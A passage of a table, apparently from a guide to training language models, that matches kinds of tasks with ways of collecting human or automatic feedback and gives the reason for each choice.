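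| Different audiences | Demonstrations labelled by audience | Writers can show what suits each group, and pooled choices favour the largest |
| Tone and taste | Comparisons | Many answers are good, and people can recognise the better one |
| Open-ended chat | Comparisons, with people judging the hard cases | Few expert answers exist, and models can judge the easy cases cheaply |
| Products with many users | Logged choices, reactions and edits | Users supply them as they work, though they may reward pleasing answers |
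| Answers that a program can check | Automatic checks | Checks are cheap and don't depend on taste |
| Long professional work | Expert-written rubrics, with sample answers | One rubric can score thousands of answers |
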